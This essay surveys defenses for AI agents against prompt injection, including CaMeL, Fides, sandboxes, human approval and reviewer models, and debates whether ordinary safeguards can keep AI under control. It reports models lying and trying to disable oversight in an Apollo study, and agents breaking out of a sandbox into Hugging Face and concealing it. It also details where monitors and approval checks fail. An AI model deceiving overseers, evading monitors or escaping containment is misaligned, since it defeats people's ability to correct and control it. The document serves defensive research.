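Designing agents to resist prompt injection makes them less flexible. A group of 11 researchers from companies and universities including Google, Microsoft and ETH Zürich has proposed several secure designs. Their abstract, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, says the designs work by preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". This limitation matters, since people often buy an agent because they don't know in advance what they will ask it to do.

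A sandbox can confine an agent to certain folders and network addresses, but it limits only what runs inside it. The built-in sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers shell commands, while the agent's own file tools and its connections to other services run outside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. They can fail outright, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

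### Separating the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Tramèr helped design, is meant to provide firm security guarantees without removing all of an agent's access. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the agent between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and decides what to do, but never sees emails or files. A quarantined model reads the emails and files but has no tools.

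In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model writes a short program from the request alone. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.
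2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. Even if hidden text in the email misleads it, it can't take any action.
3. The software that runs the program tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the software checks the tags against a security policy. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, it asks the user.

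CaMeL added steps 3 and 4. In Willison's original proposal, an attacker could not have added a new action to the plan but could have changed the address, sending the message to the wrong person. CaMeL's designers pointed out this flaw, and Willison agreed.

In the inbox case, the program would fetch the emails, have them summarized and show the summary. No step sends anything, and the stranger's text can't add one. The text could still make the summary wrong, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions and controls where data may go but cannot check whether the content is true.

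*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents Fides, a related design from Microsoft that also tracks where data came from. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules behind such systems. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and anything derived from both public and secret data is secret. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it. Under a separate rule, it may send data only if every recipient has permission to read it. An ordinary program enforces these rules, so a cleverly worded email has no effect on them.

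Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated offices, banks, chat workspaces and travel agencies. It places attacks in the material the agent reads, then measures how often they succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. CaMeL's designers wrote that their system "effectively solves" the benchmark. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), two attacks succeeded in their evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to act on a document's contents, a case the designers say CaMeL is not meant to prevent. In the other, the agent had only quoted some hotel reviews, which the benchmark's automatic scoring counted as a successful attack.

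Later tests support the security result but disagree about how much the design reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, whereas Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for designs of this type at up to 30%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks got past CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The developers of that system ran the comparison, so they had an interest in the result, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. The rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus*, which also presents a competing system, found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

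Some of the disagreement probably comes from setup. The privileged model has to write code to handle tool results it never receives. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that they had to add a description of each tool's output before CaMeL would work reasonably well. Results also vary by model. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If that trend continues, the loss may become easy to accept.

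The same researchers tested CaMeL on systems of several agents working together, using their own extension of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran it separately. The protection lapsed where one agent passed work to another, because the second agent treated everything it received as its user's instruction. When the researchers made agents pass outside data through a separate channel, no attack succeeded. The 12.9% average comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might. AgentDojo may have become too easy to show what CaMeL adds to a frontier model.

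CaMeL also uses more computing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version for agents that operate a desktop had a token overhead of 1.88×, compared with 29.6× for a similar adaptation of Fides. Somebody also has to write and update the security policies. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this and worry that users who are asked too many questions will stop thinking about their answers.

### When human approval works

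Asking a person for approval is the oldest of these safeguards and seems the most natural. The agent proposes an action, the software pauses, and the user approves or refuses. This works if the user reads the request, understands what the action would do, and knows something the agent doesn't, such as that nobody asked the agent to send those messages.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are for harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can disagree when asked about the work as a whole. Many would rather not answer individual permission requests at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned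 off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is approval fatigue, and the effect is large, but fatigue is only part of the problem. The testers let through about five in six dangerous commands while still fresh. Perhaps they didn't recognize the danger, or didn't care much about a test environment that wasn't theirs. Developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check. Even so, 13.6% would need a very large correction to become a figure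 that a security team could rely on.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use, because Claude could work freely inside the boundary and needed permission only to cross it. Designs such as Fides can also reduce requests, since they need a person only for actions that the policy can't clear. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an agent given an email that lists ten tasks could ask the user for approval ten times, or ask once whether to trust the email. On AgentDojo, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than Fides.

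They also think that researchers have been overstating the drawbacks of secure designs. The usual comparison is between a secured agent working with no human help and an undefended agent that can take any action without approval. In practice, a company would make the undefended agent ask permission for every consequential step. Once those requests are counted against it, the secured agent compares much better. This is a good argument, and the evidence on approval fatigue strengthens it, because the undefended agent depends on permission requests that people approve without much scrutiny.

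The other remedy is to save human attention for actions that deserve it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory approval for payments, the use of credentials, data exports, changes to access, and destructive operations. The email assistant would then open messages without asking, but would ask clearly before sending internal messages to an address it has never used. Nobody seems to have measured how well people handle a few serious questions a day. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, though users may reject a plan because it is poor rather than unsafe.

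### Letting a second model approve

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing most of these approval requests with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer. It also withholds the material the agent has read, so that a stranger's email can't reach the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

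Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It missed 116, and the testers had caught only six of those. At least under these conditions, adding a human check to auto mode would have stopped very few more.

Auto mode is less effective when an agent oversteps while trying to help. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of such actions in a small sample of 52 from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode could be worse than approving actions manually for someone who carefully reads every request, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

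The results against prompt injection are better. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attack attempts in 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent reviewer was 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterward, so that comparison may be out of date. Auto mode's reviewer had few attacks to stop, since only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average even with permission checks off.

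Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has hijacked it, or it is misaligned. The response in all four cases is to block the action, and Timothy B. Lee's argument for ordinary safeguards relies on much the same techniques. But Anthropic tuned the reviewer on overeager behavior and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of those. Anthropic said when it published the list that it did not yet see misaligned models in practice.

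CaMeL and Fides depend even more on the agent being trustworthy. As Kolluri and colleagues state, these designs treat the planning model as trusted and the data as the threat. That assumption is sensible when the danger is an email from a stranger. But if the planning model had aims of its own, the rules about untrusted data would not apply to its decisions, because it writes the program. Least privilege, a sandbox and policies on who may receive which data would still limit it, as long as they held.

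## The view that ordinary engineering and institutions are enough

Takeover skeptics expect such limits to hold most of the time, and people to notice and repair them when they fail. Timothy B. Lee argues this about agents in his 2025 essay in Understanding AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a coauthor of the Princeton reliability study, argue it about AI as a whole.

### Supervising agents like employees

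Lee wants to limit how much power people give AI agents. Agents would do routine work, while people supervised them and kept the strategic decisions. He disagrees with the common assumption that people will hand agents more and more power, so that safety depends mainly on making the agents benevolent.

Lee's model is the way companies supervise employees, who may also have aims of their own. A new hire gets a key to their office and a login for the files the job requires. A company can't apply least privilege very strictly to people, since employees do many different tasks and nobody can predict everything they will need. Agents are easier to restrict, because each task can have its own copy in its own sandbox, usually without real customer data. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules already ran each copy on its own virtual machine when Lee wrote. If the result is poor, the user deletes that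 copy and tries again.

An agent's work still has to leave the sandbox to be useful. For code, Lee points to the routine that many software companies follow with human programmers. A version-control system records every change, so the company can undo a bad one. Automated tests catch many faults, and an experienced developer reviews the change. The company may then release it to employees, volunteers or 1% of users before everyone gets it. The amount of review depends on how much harm a mistake could do, so a game startup might skip formal review while a hospital might spend months on it. Lee expects agents to make this routine stricter, since they can write tests and give programmers more time to review code. One of his readers replied that the tests agents write often don't check the right thing.

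Lee finds the same pattern outside software, where someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. Architects draw plans for a factory before builders start, and a medical researcher submits a study to an ethics board. Lee expects agents to write many of these proposals and to help people assess them. He doesn't think smarter agents will make human review pointless, because even a very intelligent agent can't use information it doesn't have. A chief executive who sees the blueprint may realize she left a goal out of her instructions, and a contractor may know something nobody wrote down.

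Lee therefore concludes that it doesn't matter very much whether agents can scheme. He discusses an Apollo Research study in which models received one goal in their standing instructions and a conflicting one from the user. Several models sometimes lied about what they were doing or tried to disable oversight. Lee accepts this finding, but he thinks companies can treat agents the way they treat executives, by limiting what a dishonest one can do without first working out which ones are dishonest.

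This is a good argument, largely because it doesn't require anyone to determine a model's motives. The comparison with employees is weaker in two places. The threat of dismissal or prosecution restrains many dishonest employees but means little to an agent. And a thousand copies of an agent share one model, so they may all fail in the same way without the conspiracy that a thousand employees would need to commit the same fraud on the same day.

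### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. It covers much more than agents. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they allow for enormous effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

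Much of the argument depends on AI being adopted slowly. "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes better AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the adoption of those products, which it predicts will take decades. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to reorganize their buildings and workforces around production lines.

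They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as assessing criminal risk. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer models are harder to check. For example, a tool that the software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves.

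Slow adoption gives people time to find an AI agent's faults while the stakes are low. In one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

Some of the evidence for slow adoption is now dated. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a finding that generative AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of US work hours in August 2024. Two years later, ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reported that 65% of businesses were using autonomous agents. That figure shows how many firms have agents, not how much they depend on them, a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor insist on. In December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned in *Load-Bearing*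 that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. This is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which predicts the most caution in infrastructure.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, also disputes the slow-diffusion thesis, one of six it challenges. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts much of the point about timing but argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and leaves open what the technology will eventually do.

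Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the claim. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a June 2026 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explained that slow diffusion supports their views on jobs, while their views on misuse depend on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Neither a criminal nor an AI company testing its newest model has to wait for a large organization to change its procedures. The break-in at Hugging Face that July began with such a test.

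### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared path to loss of control into two steps. First, AI systems become more capable and so gain more power. Then people can no longer control them. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, in the hope that powerful systems will act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they want to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

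Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate reason for not relying on the model to prevent misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the person using the email knows whether it will be combined with stolen data and a target list. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such outside defenses would also protect people from a misaligned system. This seems right for attacks from outside, but the defenses help less when a company has already given the agent legitimate access to its files.

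For agents inside an organization, they reject requiring human approval of every action because they think the person would start approving actions without checking them, or a competitor with a less safe product would win. They look for methods between that and simply trusting the model. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and monitoring software can call in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Engineers can make actions reversible and use mathematical proofs to check critical code. Systems can also have circuit breakers that stop everything when a measure crosses a limit, like those financial regulators introduced after automated trading apparently contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash. Simpler and more dependable AI systems can watch more capable ones.

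Proponents of this view also treat deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and better AI makes deception easier to detect. Some research suggests that deception may not be the main problem. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers found that models' errors become more scattered as tasks get harder. The researchers predict that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Circuit breakers are well suited to such accidents. Kinne accepts the measurements but objects that they come from tests with known right answers, which are a poor guide to open-ended work.

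Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the question. According to oliviahelens, nuclear war is the better comparison, because the outcome depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI. Both comparisons fit part of the problem. Research might show whether a given training method produces hidden aims, but no measurement today can show how carefully companies will use the resulting systems.

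Given this uncertainty, they want governments to focus on resilience through early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defenses for critical software. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, since one stolen model or one shared flaw could then do great damage. They admit that some of their recommendations, including openly released models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. If they are wrong about superintelligence, that could be a serious mistake, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

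### What changed in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face led Narayanan and Kapoor to revise their position. In September they published a 13,000-word reassessment, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in AI as Normal Technology. In November they and Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, a nonprofit research group, and set out its outlook. They expect rapid progress and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research.

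| Issue | April 2025 | September and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling agents | Requires no technical breakthrough | "Not a solved problem", and needs more investment as agents improve |
| Companies' precautions | Market forces often provide enough incentive, and regulation should fill the gaps | They were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions; companies should be liable for what their agents do |
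| Where risks arise | Mostly in deployment | Also in development and testing |
| AI automating AI research | A gradual increase is likelier than a sudden break | Researchers should test for it often; agents can't yet do open-ended research |

They also concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. They still think an extra dollar does more good spent on controls outside the model than on alignment, and they say that known controls would have prevented the break-in. Kapoor and colleagues describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defenses and resilience as the most neglected part.

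Societal resilience may no longer be neglected. ITPro reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. ITPro also asked more than 50 experts what "AI resilience" means and found no agreement. Some vendors use the term for restoring files after an agent deletes them, which is useful but not what Kapoor and colleagues mean.

In 2025 they predicted that ordinary methods would be enough. In the revision, they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments make the right investments. A reader could agree with that and still predict a disaster, expecting that those investments won't be made.

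They think the events of 2026 support their expectation that dangerous behavior would appear gradually, because it came to light while the agents were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from able to do serious harm. Other skeptics are blunter. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) writes that people can simply unplug today's AI, and that companies should be made to monitor their systems, as airlines, banks and power plants already do. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two veterans of environmental debates see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

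The public reaction to the break-in suggests that institutions can learn from a failure. Gyges notes one big incident in July and none since. But four months is a short record, and people discovered the July incident because the agents hid it badly, so they may have missed others that were hidden better.

### Whether competition would remove the checks

Lee wrote his essay partly to answer the main objection to this view, which is that competition could force organizations to abandon safeguards even if they work. In a 2024 paper that he quotes, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue that as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to rivals that do.

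Lee replies that many organizations could already be far more productive with less oversight, but they keep it. In finance, health care, aviation and similar industries, the harm from a serious mistake outweighs the benefit of extra speed. The person who signs off on a bad decision may face professional or legal consequences, but people don't lose their jobs for holding too many meetings. He adds that review delays most big decisions very little, because they can take effect only as fast as the physical world allows.

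Lee's reply is strong for factories and drug trials but much weaker for software, and AI research consists largely of software. Suppose a factory takes 24 months to build and managers spend another month reviewing the plans. Skipping the review would save 1 month in 25, or 4%, and no sensible company would take that risk to save so little time. Now suppose an agent needs an hour to write and release a software change, and the change waits eight working hours for a reviewer. Skipping the review would make the process nine times as fast.

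One of his readers cited figures from Google in which AI generated 30% of the code but engineers worked only 10% faster. The reader took this to mean that deciding what to build and checking the result still take most of the effort. That is reassuring for anyone worried that people have already stopped overseeing the work, but it also means that a company in a hurry would try to save time on checking.

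When Lee tested Claude Code, it asked for permission before running commands. He often didn't understand the requests and soon tired of them, so he gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He recognizes this as the dilemma that Bengio and Hinton describe, though he had no competitors and gave up the check simply because it was tedious. He kept another safeguard, which limited Claude Code to the folder he was working in. His experience suggests that people will abandon safeguards that demand constant attention but keep those that don't. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue and supports Lee's preference for restricting access over approving each step, but it does not support his confidence that human review will last.

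Readers challenged Lee on this in the comments at Understanding AI. One pointed out that people defer to experts all the time, and that lawyers had already filed AI-written documents without checking them. Lee appears to have replied that some of those lawyers got into serious trouble and that the profession learned from it. Institutions do correct themselves this way, but only if the early mistakes are small enough to recover from. Another reader raised the case of a bodyguard or an army, where a slow decision can be fatal. Lee, if the reply is his, conceded that combat is harder and predicted that armies will let machines make some tactical decisions, with bad consequences, while generals keep control of strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so neither account is much help where competition is fiercest.

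For companies, Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer than Lee's. They agree that races to cut safety costs are common, and give steamboats, mining and meatpacking as examples. Such races happen when a company can make other people pay for its accidents, and they stop when regulators make the company pay. Waymo was the most careful developer of self-driving cars and did best, while Cruise lost its license and Uber sold its program. Social media is a counterexample, because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow to act.

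AI developers currently look more like social media companies than carmakers. Their accidents can affect other people, as OpenAI's affected Hugging Face, and their main rivals are racing toward the same goal. oliviahelens adds that people at these companies who care about safety may feel obliged to hurry, because they believe that a careful company has to reach superintelligence first. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed liability and standards of organizational governance to change these incentives. They therefore answer the competition objection with a policy proposal, whereas Lee predicts that existing incentives will be enough.

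### The premise about capability

Lee limits his claim to the scenario in which AI gains power because people gradually delegate more to it. He takes engineered viruses seriously and would consider tighter control of laboratories. He sets aside a "fast takeoff", in which one AI rapidly improves itself until it is more powerful than all of humanity, because he does not believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence.

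The reader who objected that a sandbox holds only an agent unable to break out also argued that human approval fails if the agent can persuade the person giving it, for example by producing good plans so reliably that the person stops checking them. Someone who again appears to be Lee replied in the comments that this is the core disagreement in the AI safety debate. He wrote that some people have "an almost religious conviction" that intelligence can overcome any obstacle, whereas he thinks knowledge, relationships, physical resources and infrastructure matter relatively more.

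That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks intelligence can do anything, but the reader's objection rests on a much weaker claim. Getting out of a sandbox takes skill at finding software flaws, and an agent can have that skill and still be hopeless at politics or unable to build a power station. The agents that got out in July 2026 were not superintelligent. Lee's argument depends on safeguards staying ahead of the agents they hold, year after year, and someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still doubt that they will.

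Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a different version of the premise. They think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. oliviahelens calls this true by construction, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it, and points to chess, where teams of a human and a computer used to beat computers playing alone, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor explain chess as a special case that depends on speed. The comparison with people using AI is still relevant to oversight, because AI tools do help supervisors. In Anthropic's experiment, an AI reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But the supervisor has to be able to trust the tool, and a model checking another copy of itself may miss the same problems.

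They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction failed, it would count against their view. The forecasting prediction is close to being tested. According to oliviahelens, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had passed the median member of the public and expects them to match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction, but it would come close. On persuasion, the critic cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 usually beat people in online debates when it had personal information about its opponents. Changing one's mind in a debate doesn't require acting against one's own interests, so the result doesn't bear directly on the prediction.

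Experts also disagree about how fast AI will progress. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, expects AI to start automating AI research soon. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he predicts much faster progress within a year or two and puts the chance of a takeover near 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, agree there is evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. They find it less clear how much this will speed up capabilities or whether it will create severe risks. Their view is probably the safer one for now, but it is much less skeptical than Lee's.

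Some of Lee's argument still holds without the premise. Keeping an agent away from data it doesn't need still prevents mistakes and makes any attack harder, and a company can still take a month to study plans for a factory. But his conclusion that scheming hardly matters no longer follows. If an agent might be able to get past its limits, a company needs to know whether it would try, and Lee's approach was attractive because nobody had to answer that question.

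Narayanan and Kapoor's revised position is stronger, because they now expect control to need constant improvement. But they count on slow institutions to delay AI's effects, and safety standards, liability law and companies' habits are also institutions that change slowly. Slow adoption offers no protection inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as training ends. If capabilities improve as quickly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, safeguards could fall behind there first.

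## The view that people can agree on safeguards without agreeing on extinction

People who disagree about whether safeguards will keep up with AI may still want the same safeguards today. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) explains that people with different moral principles can often agree on how to decide a legal case, and on a fairly narrow reason for the decision, without settling their disagreement about principles. If an abstract question divides them, they move to a more specific one. For example, two judges might both order a landlord to repair a staircase, one because tenants have a right to safety and the other because injuries cost more than repairs.

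Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorized agreement when people agree on what to do but not on why. In the case of AI agents, skeptics could support safeguards without accepting the extinction argument, and people who believe the argument would not have to give it up.

### From the courts to AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Researchers seemed to be splitting into those concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with what far more advanced systems might do. Stix and Maas recommend Sunstein's kind of agreement when the underlying dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon and a practical problem can't wait. The dispute over extinction clearly won't be resolved soon. The urgency of the practical problems is more debatable, and Stix and Maas admit that they assume it. That assumption is easier to accept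 now that agents have deleted companies' live databases.

In one example, people who fear that criminals will use published research and people who fear the open development of advanced AI both want researchers to consider possible misuse before they publish. The two groups can support the same publication rules.

Stix and Maas also argue that a divided field loses influence, because policymakers start to treat it as a collection of interest groups. They give three historical cases. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists united against missile defenses helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to interest politicians in responsible development. Three hand-picked cases can't show that unity caused the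 successes, but the explanation is plausible.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have drawbacks. Because the parties never examine where their agreement ends, it can break down without warning when the technology changes. It can also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. And the parties may agree only on something too vague to commit anyone to anything, such as a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas would rather see agreement on a certification scheme with named tests.

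### What the authors of two opposing forecasts agreed on

The most direct attempt at such an agreement is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Three "AI 2027" writers wrote it with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Carlini had brought the group together, and he wrote the first draft. The paper grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

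Much of the 11-point statement depends on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best people and do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What they agreed on | What they still disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and would not be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade | Whether it probably will arrive by then, and whether a lab could build it without long feedback from the real world |
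| Benchmarks | AI may outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How well the scores predict useful work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029 | Whether developers will fix such faults within about ten years or take much longer |
| Size of the effects | At least as large as the internet's | Whether something far larger will quickly follow |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never rely on alignment alone | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman systems |
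| Critical systems | Current AI should not control them autonomously | The "AI 2027" authors might hand over some responsibilities later, given much stronger proof of safety |
| Transparency and government | Developers should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits; governments need more expertise | No disagreement stated |
| Use across the economy | Generally good, and helpful for building defenses | No disagreement stated |
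| Secret, rapid progress | Dangerous, so governments should watch for it | Whether automating AI research would cause an explosion in capabilities or run into other limits |

The statement is more specific than most appeals for unity. It isn't a compromise between the two forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor have written separately about why a "middle ground" between them is hard to find. The authors can agree on a lot because most of their remaining disagreements are about systems that didn't exist in 2025, but this also limits how long the agreement can last.

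Some of the forecasts they shared already look wrong. They expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that it couldn't work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. By late 2026, AI had made major discoveries in mathematics, and agents were handling long technical tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as in the "AI 2027" scenario. The policy proposals have held up better, because the case for audits or whistleblower protection doesn't depend on what AI can do by a given date. Stix and Maas had predicted this advantage of policies that people can support for different reasons.

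The authors did not say how safe a model must be before its developer may release it, or what finding should make a developer stop.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start from shared goals in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They propose that humanity needs a way to live with AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Almost everyone in this dispute could accept these goals. Sunstein's method would instead start with a particular rule.

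### How much safety research depends on the extinction argument

If people can support safeguards for reasons other than preventing extinction, there should already be plenty of safety research that doesn't mention extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for such research for their paper *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They worry that treating AI safety as a project to prevent extinction may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general.

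They searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on November 1, 2023, and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing work related to 11 influential papers. After screening titles and abstracts and reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 383, about one in seven. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow field.

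The 383 papers covered eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where messy data makes a system perform badly. Inadequate monitoring and badly specified systems came next. The least common was "undesirable behavior", a category that covers systems resisting correction and includes the few papers directly about existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete safety measures.

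The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research doesn't need the extinction argument. It doesn't reliably measure how much work existential-risk researchers do, because its search missed most of the preprints, company reports and forum posts where they publish much of it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this limitation. The categories also hide some of that work, because papers on AI with the wrong goals fall under "lack of control enforcement". The review counted papers and didn't ask people how they react to talk of extinction, so the three drawbacks that motivated it remain plausible guesses. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't dismiss existential risk, which they call a significant area of research and policy debate.

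In a follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) added papers from 35 labs and from individual researchers, then compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and existing harms, while safety researchers wrote more about risks they expected from new capabilities. Both wrote about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The analysis covered only titles and abstracts, so it is better evidence of shared topics than of shared conclusions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working together on shared problems without first trying to reconcile the two worldviews. They also warn against "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two groups attend the same conference but talk past each other, or one uses the other's concerns as cover.

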